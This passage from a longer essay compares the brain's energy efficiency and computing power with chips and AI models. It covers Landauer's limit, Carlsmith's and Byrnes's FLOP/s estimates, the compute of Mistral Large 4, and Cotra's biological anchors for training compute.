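Sandberg took a different approach and estimated how much information the brain loses as it works. Small uncertainties about the state of a network of neurons tend to grow, and each time the range of possible states doubles, one bit of information about the network has gone. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that a network of simple model neurons loses about 1 bit per spike. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, the brain loses 10^11 bits per second, and the minimum energy for that is

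10^11 × 3.0 × 10^-21 = 3.0 × 10^-10 watts

The brain uses nearly 11 orders of magnitude more.

Sandberg and Cannell disagree mainly about the minimum, since their figures for what the brain uses differ only by a factor of two. Sandberg treats a spike as a single yes-or-no decision. Cannell counts everything that happens when the spike arrives. It reaches about 8,000 synapses, each of which moves about 100,000 charged particles, and he allows each particle about five times Landauer's energy:

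8,000 × 100,000 × 5 = 4 × 10^9

This accounts for almost all of the difference between a minimum of 3.0 × 10^-10 watts and one of about 1 watt.

Neither figure is a minimum for intelligence, because each applies to a particular kind of machine. Cannell's is for a machine that keeps the brain's wiring and its noisy currents. Sandberg's assumes much less about the machine's design, but it still assumes that the machine reproduces the activity of every neuron. Sandberg calls his figure a very weak bound. It relies on a very simple model, so real neurons may lose more information.

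Jess Riedel, another physicist whom Carlsmith consulted, also thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives his example of biological systems that use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. If Sandberg and Riedel are right, the claim in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* that the brain has almost reached the minimum is badly wrong.

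Wolpert, on the other hand, presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of it. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, show how the brain could be both highly optimised and far from the limit. They count spikes and the release of chemical messengers as communication, and find that communication in the cortex uses about 3.5 watts while computation uses 0.1. The split is uncertain, as their earlier paper, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much.

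By one estimate, a neuron processes about 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than physics allows, even counting only the energy used for computation. The model behind this estimate also predicts that a neuron would process the most bits per joule if it needed about 2,000 incoming signals to fire, which is close to the 2,500 calculated by another method. So a neuron may be nearly as efficient as a cell of its kind can be, even though it is far from the physical limit.

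### Energy per operation in synapses and chips

Sandberg reports an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that a spike uses about 10^-10 joules and transmitting a signal at one synapse uses about 10^-14. Measurements of metabolism give a similar result. According to *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), an average synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second. At 10^-19 joules per molecule, this is about 2 × 10^-14 joules per second, enough for a couple of transmissions each second.

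A chip can do arithmetic with about as little energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 2 × 10^-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers. But fetching those numbers from memory can take 1.3 × 10^-9 joules, about 64,000 times as much. A chip's average energy per FLOP falls between the two, because the chip can use a number several times after fetching it. The graphics chip that Sandberg used as an example in 2016 averaged 4 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP. AI chips of the mid-2020s use less, very roughly 10^-12 joules per FLOP (10^15 FLOP per second on a kilowatt), partly because they work with shorter numbers.

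| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission at one synapse | 10^-14 | 3 million |
| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip | 2 × 10^-14 | 7 million |
| One FLOP on a recent AI chip, very roughly | 10^-12 | 300 million |
| One spike | 10^-10 | 30 billion |
| Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory | 1.3 × 10^-9 | 400 billion |

The brain saves energy mainly by storing each weight in the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that moving all the weights of a brain-sized network 3 centimetres from memory to processor would take almost 3,000 joules, or about 300 kilowatts if done 100 times a second. Storing weights this way gives brains an advantage over present chips, but it doesn't depend on being alive. Engineers are already working on chips that store weights where they do the arithmetic.

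These figures also don't measure how efficiently a brain or a chip does any particular task. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* points out that FLOP/s measure what a computer can do for its user, whereas the number of signals at synapses describes only what goes on inside a brain. If a person takes a minute to multiply two long numbers, the brain uses 1,200 joules, about 10^15 times as much as an AI chip needs for one multiplication. The comparison would be very different for recognising a face. A fair test would measure the energy each system needs to finish the same task.

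### The energy needed to simulate a brain

Some writers argue that intelligent machines are far off, or impossible with present technology, because of the energy they would need. Sandberg quotes Krauss, who wrote in 2015 that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, at least about half of all the power humanity used. Krauss put the brain's power at 10 watts, lower by a factor of 10^12. Computers would have to double their efficiency about 40 times to close that gap, which he expected to take 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg cites evidence that efficiency had been doubling every 1.57 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take 63 years.

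Krauss didn't say how much computing he thought a mind needed, so Sandberg worked backwards from the 10 terawatts. Using an average of 2.5 × 10^-8 joules per operation for the computers of the time, he got 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. At 10^-12 joules per operation, that would take 400 megawatts. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second would take only 10 kilowatts at that efficiency. Krauss's figure therefore depends on the chip and on the model of the brain, and it doesn't apply to a machine that thinks without simulating a brain.

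Stiefel and Coggan (2023) give a much more explicit calculation in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate mouse brain tissue in great biological detail. Its supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, and took more than eight hours to simulate one second. Scaled up to a human brain, with 10,000 times as many neurons, the simulation would use 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than real time.

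They then estimate the power of a superintelligence with what they call the Erasi equation:

*E* = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*(brain) is the power a brain uses, which they put at 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more energy a computer uses for the same work, which they put at 2.7 × 10^13. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, and *s* is the factor by which it must surpass them, which they set at 3. With *G* = 1, the machine would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. With *G* = 8 billion, it would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

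The ratio of 2.7 gigawatts to 12 watts is 2.3 × 10^8, not the 9 × 10^8 they state, so *f* should be about 7 × 10^12. With the corrected figure, the machine would still need about 200 times the US capacity to surpass one person, so the error doesn't change their conclusion.

The estimated power needed to simulate a human brain depends on the choice of simulation. *AHaH Computing* (2014) scales up an IBM simulation with a billion neurons, about as many as in a cat's cortex, and estimates that simulating a human cortex in real time would take just over 7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan estimate about 8 × 10^13 watts for a whole human brain in real time, more than 10,000 times as much. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) simulated 15 billion simplified neurons on 1,000 graphics chips, but gave each neuron only 100 incoming synapses. The power estimates differ mainly because the modellers chose different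 levels of detail and used different computers.

Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, and that leaving out precise biological detail might save a factor of 1,000. But they assume that equal intelligence takes the same amount of computation, and they rule out clever programs as a way to reduce it. They compare this to an ox and a car, which must do the same work to pull a cart the same distance. The work of pulling a cart can be calculated from force and distance, without studying the ox. Nobody has a similar formula for thinking, so Stiefel and Coggan use the energy it takes to simulate a brain. Their equation shows that a very detailed simulation would need an impractical amount of energy on the computers they consider. It shows the same for intelligence only if equal intelligence does require equal computation, which the two sides dispute.

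### Efficient for an animal

Even if Cannell is right that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional computer can be within the brain's limits, machines are free of most of those limits. They include the energy an animal can get from food, a temperature of about 310 kelvin, and parts that cells can make. Cannell thinks brains are slow because speed takes energy. He calculates that a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts instead of 10 watts. No animal could eat enough to supply that, but a single rack of computers in a data centre can use as much.

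Unlike a brain, a computer could be cooled with liquid nitrogen. Landauer's limit falls with temperature, so the computer could then erase a bit with about a quarter of the energy needed at room temperature. But the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved, unless the surroundings were cold too.

A machine that uses more energy than a brain is more expensive to run, but it can still be intelligent. One of the critics in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* didn't think the dispute about wires mattered much, because the electricity would be affordable even for a machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's power. Such a machine would use 20 kilowatts, or about $2 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell expected that with the right software, graphics chips from 2021 could run a brain-sized model for about 1 kilowatt per copy,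 if they ran many copies at once.

A large enough gap would still matter in practice. A machine that needed a billion times the brain's power would use 20 gigawatts, the output of about 20 large nuclear reactors, and few people could afford to run one. To show that intelligent machines face such a gap, someone would have to measure the energy machines use to do the same tasks as people, not the energy they use to imitate neurons.

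## The computing power of brains and of running AI models

The power an intelligent machine would use depends largely on how much computing it has to do. Krauss's figures implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second for a human mind, which is 40,000 times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16. Nobody can measure this number directly, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what the brain does.

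### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the first to estimate the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second for the brain. The computers AI researchers used at the time performed about 10^6.

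His best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats its job as detecting edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

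The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

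Moravec expected computers of this power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. That was roughly right, since a gaming graphics card released in 2022 can do nearly 10^14 FLOP/s. A computer with this card doesn't have human abilities, so either the estimate of the brain's computing power was too low or the right software is still missing.

### Counting the brain's signals

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compares four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model can therefore leave out the cell's inner workings if it responds to incoming signals as the cell does.

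Carlsmith assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which receives a spike between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP for each arrival, and he allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated, so the total is

10^13 × 1 to 10^15 × 100 = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure is roughly enough to run a single-point Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron in the brain.

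He expects learning to fit within the same range, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. He also expects the signals that Thagard emphasises, such as hormones and diffusing gases, to add little to the computing power needed. They are mostly slower, less precise or less common than spikes, so a computer wouldn't have to update them as often or in as many places, even though they may matter a great deal to behaviour.

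The range could be too low. Carlsmith calculates that the brain would need about 10^21 FLOP/s if simulating each neuron took the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained. With the much smaller network that Spieler and colleagues built later, the figure would be about 10^18. Both networks simulate a large cortical neuron, but most of the brain's neurons are much smaller cells in the cerebellum. Simulating only the cortex's 16 billion neurons with the smaller network would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just above the top of Carlsmith's range.

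The range could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, and because evolution couldn't redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive, but he warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain in detail, rather than to do its tasks, vary much more. Carlsmith reports that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's figures from 2008 range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that follows single molecules. Most participants at a workshop on emulation thought the necessary level was between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

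### Programs that already do part of the brain's work

Moravec's retina calculation uses what Carlsmith calls the functional method, which estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up what computers use to do the job of one part of it. Carlsmith objects that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, including anticipating motion, adapting to changing light and signaling when something expected fails to appear. Deep networks that predict the firing of retinal cells would need something like 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, and they still don't capture everything it does.

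Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as large, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations per second for the brain, while scaling up the figures from the deep networks gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, using a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and the task would occupy 1 percent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons. For the whole brain that gives

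10^10 × 100 / 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

or 10^16 with the smaller percentage. He admits that these inputs are "very made-up", and other choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. The calculation is still a weak check on the mechanistic range. For the brain to need much more than 10^17, the network would have to be an extremely poor substitute for the tissue that recognises pictures.

### Physical limits and communication

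The third method uses Landauer's limit. A brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, and only about 10^19 if each erased as many bits as today's digital multipliers do. These figures aren't strict upper bounds, because the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP and might erase far fewer bits. Even so, several, but not all, of the experts Carlsmith asked were quite confident that the true requirement is much lower.

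The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. It assumes that a well-designed system has about as much computing power as its communication can supply with data. AI Impacts estimated that between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 signals pass through the brain's synapses per second. Eight supercomputers had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each comparable step per second in a search through a network. At that ratio, the brain would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Christiano's rougher comparison with a single graphics chip gave 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith hasn't checked either estimate.

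| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes, synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, using Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using deep networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, using image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Landauer's limit, one bit per operation | at most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, using supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

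The methods aren't fully independent. Several rely on the same counts of neurons and synapses, and almost all assume that neuroscientists have identified the brain's main signals.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and he gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. These are amounts that would be enough with the right software, and the minimum could be lower than every figure in the table. He also thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a number of FLOP/s to be "equivalent" to a brain. Similarly, an engineer can work out how many bricks a bridge would need to carry the same traffic as a steel one, but no particular number of bricks is equivalent to the steel.

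### Byrnes, Cannell and the gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) argues for a low estimate of the computing power AGI needs. He gives a 75 percent chance that a gaming PC with a single Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI that thinks at human speed and invents science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did. He assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

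He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals and takes the lower values. About 10^14 synapses, which rarely receive spikes, get a total of 10^13 to 10^14 spikes per second, and he thinks 1 FLOP is enough for each spike. He would then divide the result by perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the method directly for a chip without simulating neurons. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a generous upper limit. The RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

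Byrnes illustrates the saving with the same kind of program that Lee discussed, an emulator for an old games console. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to match its speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times as fast, yet emulators good enough for playing the games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The programmers of those earlier emulators knew which games had to work, whereas nobody yet knows the method of learning that Byrnes wants to write directly. He also doesn't justify the factor of 100.

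He also argues that the brain has learned much less than its number of synapses suggests. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and general facts, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach about the same total. This total is about a thousandth of a bit for each of 10^14 synapses.

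In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even at that limit, each synapse would hold only about a hundredth of a bit. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because each one stores information and also computes with it, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the visual cortex, each small patch of tissue also has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas an artificial network can learn this once and apply it across the whole picture.

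Cannell replied that a graphics card couldn't run such a circuit at full speed. These chips reach that speed only when they multiply complete tables of numbers. Each neuron connects to a small fraction of its neighbours, so a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, and the chip would multiply those too. Cannell estimates the table would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses. Running through 10^15 entries 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

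Cannell thinks memory is an even tighter limit. If the weights of 10^14 synapses take a byte each and the chip has to fetch one for every signal, it must move about 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can move 10^12, so the job would take about 100 cards. Byrnes had already argued that the card could read through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second. But Cannell thinks compactly stored information is slow to use. For instance, a network that stores a three-dimensional scene compactly has to use all of its parameters to work out a single point, while a computer can look the point up in a bulkier table.

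Byrnes doubts that the brain's extra synapses save it much computing. Using his upper limit for the brain, he estimated that a tenth of the cortex performs about 3 × 10^12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, performs 3 × 10^11 in one round of computation. If each amounts to about one thought, GPT-3 is more efficient. Cannell got about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and considered the two roughly equal, given the uncertainties. Neither could measure how much thinking a round of computation amounts to.

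Cannell's figures apply to a machine that runs the brain's circuit on graphics cards. Byrnes describes a machine that does the same tasks with a different circuit, and his estimate will stay speculative until somebody builds one. But engineers have built machines that do some of those tasks with a known amount of computing.

### An AI model of published size

Mistral Large 4 is a language model from the French company Mistral AI, which released the weights for anyone to download on 29 October 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), it has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Only some are active because the model uses just four of its 128 specialised subnetworks, called experts, plus a shared one at each step, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

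At each step the model produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs

2 × 5.2 × 10^10 ≈ 10^11 FLOP

Mistral doesn't give an output speed. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the model would use about 10^13 FLOP/s. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which can be substantial for very long documents.

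The result is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and a hundredth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that he thinks is probably enough. That is for a model writing much faster than people talk. At a normal speaking rate of about three tokens per second, the model would need only 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. But if the low end of the range is right, a model writing at full speed uses as much computing power as a whole brain, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model needs less than a brain.

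Memory is scarcer than computing power, as Cannell would expect. The arithmetic would use about an eighth of the computing power of one RTX 4090, but at one byte per parameter the model takes up 1.05 terabytes, which would require 44 cards with 24 gigabytes each. News.at reports that every example in Mistral's documentation runs the model on eight graphics processors. To write 100 tokens per second for a single user, the hardware would have to fetch 5.2 terabytes of parameters from memory every second, about five times as much as one card can fetch. Companies reduce this problem by serving many users at once, so that parameters fetched once can be used for several answers.

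With this much computing, the model can handle text and images in more than 160 languages and take in up to a million tokens at a time. According to Mistral's results, which Gerke reports in *Large 4*, the preview version solved 18 of 19 computer security challenges within 40 minutes. It also completed 59.9 percent of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of carrying out multi-step procedures largely unaided.

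Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, had completed 6.3 percent. That model has 41 billion active parameters, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), so the newer model uses only about a quarter more computation per token. Better training, or more tokens used on each task, probably explains most of the improvement.

The model still failed about 40 percent of the AutomationBench tasks. Gerke writes that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of it at software development, and Mistral itself reports that Chinese open models score higher on a broad index of ability. All of the model's results come from Mistral, and none compare it with people doing the same tasks. The results show that about 10^11 FLOP per token is enough for a lot of useful office and programming work, but not that it is enough for everything a skilled person does.

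### Counting the whole task

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for those models. A model with 100 times as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4 would use 10^15 FLOP/s at the same speed, which is still in the middle of Carlsmith's range.

FLOP/s can also be misleading when a model takes many steps to reach an answer. Current models often write a long chain of reasoning first, and for large jobs a company may run many copies in parallel as agents, which plan, use software and check each other's work. Suppose 100 copies of Mistral Large 4 work on a problem for an hour, each producing 100 tokens per second. Together they use

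100 × 10^13 × 3,600 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s uses the same amount of computation in an hour. At 10^13 FLOP/s it would take 100 hours. So a model that appears to use far less computation than a brain when it writes a sentence may use as much, or more, when it completes a difficult project. The fair measure is the total computation for a finished piece of work, including failed attempts.

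By the same measure, a person's brain uses about 3 × 10^19 FLOP on an eight-hour job if it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. Mistral Large 4 could process nearly 280 million tokens with that much computation. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the equivalent is about 2.8 million tokens, which a group of agents could use up on one large programming task.

### How small a capable model can be

Models that do a given task have been getting smaller. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* describes a model with 119 billion parameters, about 6 billion of them active. According to a post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduced, it scored 27 on a general ability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the older and much larger Mistral Large 3 scored 23. Small 4 needs less than a sixth as much computation per token as Large 3. But it got its score in a mode that reasons at length before answering,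 and if it wrote more than six or seven times as many tokens as Large 3, it would have used at least as much computation in total.

The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports Mistral's claim that a smaller model with 14 billion parameters scored 85 percent on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. At 100 tokens per second, this model would use about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right when OpenAI tested it in 2020.

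A narrow task can take far less computing power. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It solves ARC puzzles, which involve working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs, then applying it to a new grid. The model solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in the first ARC collection and 8 percent in the harder second one, more than several large language models of the time. Large models have since scored much higher on both.

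The Tiny Recursive Model improves its answer by running the same small network repeatedly, so its parameter count understates how much computation it does. It trained on many altered copies of ARC puzzles and can't hold a conversation or do anything else. It shows that some abstract puzzles don't require a large network, at least for a system built specially for them.

Chess is an older example. Byrnes quotes Christiano's remark that a program can beat people at chess with something "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes guesses that the network in such a program has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. People once thought that chess drew on all of a player's intelligence. Other work that feels demanding could also turn out to need little computing power, but we can't tell in advance which kinds.

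Each of these models lowers the known upper bound on the least computing needed for some task. An estimate of that minimum based on the best model of its day would have turned out to be too high a few years later.

### Parameters and synapses

The brain is usually estimated to have 10^14 synapses, and Mistral Large 4 has about 1 percent as many parameters. This is only a rough comparison of size, because a brain uses synapses differently from the way a model uses parameters.

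A synapse serves one connection, while a model reuses the same parameter for many tokens. At 100 tokens per second, Mistral Large 4 uses its active parameters a total of 5 × 10^12 times per second. At the firing rates Carlsmith gives, 10^14 synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes per second. Counting uses per second instead of synapses and parameters therefore reduces the brain's lead from a factor of 100 to a factor of between 2 and 20.

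In other ways a synapse does more than a parameter, since its strength changes while the brain is working and neighbouring synapses can alter its effect. If one synapse is equivalent to many parameters, the 1 percent figure overstates how close the model is to a brain in size.

But this objection doesn't affect the upper bound that a working model sets on the computing a task needs. Engineers know how much arithmetic a model uses, regardless of how much computing a synapse does, and if the model completes a task, that amount was enough. If synapses are more powerful than Carlsmith assumes, the brain would be using even more computing than the model to do the same work.

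### Missing abilities and borrowed knowledge

A language model does only part of what a brain does. Much of the brain controls movement, interprets the senses and regulates the body, and Byrnes assigns only about a tenth of the cortex to the kind of work that GPT-3 did. It may be fairer to compare a language model with that tenth. If the whole brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, a tenth of it performs 10^14, which is ten times what Mistral Large 4 uses at full speed. If the whole brain performs only 10^13, a tenth of it performs 10^12, and the model uses ten times as much. A machine with the full range of human abilities would need more computing power than a language model, but the results from language models don't show how much more.

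Another objection is that language models learned from text that human brains produced. The computing power used to run a model doesn't include the work people did to discover the facts, invent the methods and write the explanations in that text. Applying existing knowledge may take much less computing than producing new knowledge.

People also learn most of what they know from others. Someone who learns calculus at school has the same kind of brain as Newton, but a much easier task. So the objection doesn't affect the bound for work that people do using what they were taught, which covers most jobs. It matters more for original research, where people have to go beyond what anyone has written down.

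AlphaGo Zero shows that learning from people isn't always necessary. It became better than any human player at Go without studying human games, using a network with probably fewer than 50 million parameters. It could learn from millions of attempts because a computer can check the rules of Go and score every game. Most scientific questions have no comparable way to score answers automatically. Extending the bound to original research would require recording all the computing that an AI system used on a problem nobody had solved, including failed attempts.

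## Training AI compared with a human lifetime and with evolution

Producing an intelligent system usually takes far more computation than running it. We can count the computation that produced a human brain over one person's years of learning or over the whole of evolution, and compare the computation used to train AI with each.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known comparison of this kind. To forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, she had to estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. She based her estimates on biological anchors, quantities in biology that might indicate how much compute AI needs.

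The lifetime anchor treats training as the equivalent of growing up. Cotra assumes that a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, its total computation over that time is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra expected machines to need about a thousand times as much computation, partly because they learned so slowly. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some knowledge from evolution, such as about faces or how objects behave. Even a thousandfold increase seemed too low to Cotra, because companies could already afford training runs close to that size and none had produced transformative AI. She therefore raised her median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

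The neural-network anchor starts from how much computing a brain does per second. Cotra assumed a network that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Bigger networks need more training data, and she extrapolated how much more from existing ones. The training compute is then

FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points

She calls the seconds per data point the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, gives the example of answering a true-or-false question about a sentence, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. A model learning to run a company might have to wait years to find out whether a decision was good. Cotra considered short, medium and long horizons,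 with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year. For the short horizon, her result corresponds to roughly 3 × 10^13 data points:

10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31 FLOP

The genome anchor assumes the same running compute but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than all possible large brains, and engineers might do the same. The anchor's horizon is between 1 and 32 years, because evolution gets feedback about once a generation. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a network. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, so if genome size determined the cost, training a network a tenth the size of a mouse brain to learn new video games as fast as people do would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn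 this quickly.

The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all the nervous systems that came before ours. The first ones appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she put at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. The total is

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP

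Nematodes dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. By these figures, together they do slightly more computing than all the world's people. Ahuja and Schmidt re-estimated evolution's computation in 2023 and put the upper limit at 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
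| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

All of evolution involved 10^17 times as much computation as one human lifetime. Any estimate of the computation needed to produce an intelligent brain therefore depends mostly on how much of the evolution behind a newborn's brain we count.

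### What training runs have used

Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. These are 20 and 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. GPT-3 took about a third as much as a lifetime. The companies don't publish these figures, so outsiders infer them from hardware, spending and training time. Newer models don't always take more computation. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, also released in 2025, took only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

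The comparison depends on the brain's computing power. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for modelling the brain's signals, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP. Training GPT-4 took a fifth of a lifetime's computation, and training Grok 4 took five lifetimes' worth. At 10^13 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^22 FLOP, and training even GPT-3 took about 30 lifetimes' worth.

If the middle figure is roughly right, several models have used far more computation in training than a person does while growing up, yet their abilities were very uneven. Grok 4 could answer difficult science questions but solved only about 16 percent of the second collection of ARC puzzles, each of which at least two people had solved. So a lifetime's computation was not enough to produce the full range of human abilities with the methods these companies used. We can't tell from the total alone whether the shortfall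 comes from the learning method, from training on text instead of experience, or from the head start that evolution gives a newborn.

Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is about 2 × 10^14 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training today's models took far less computation than evolution did, whatever abilities they have.

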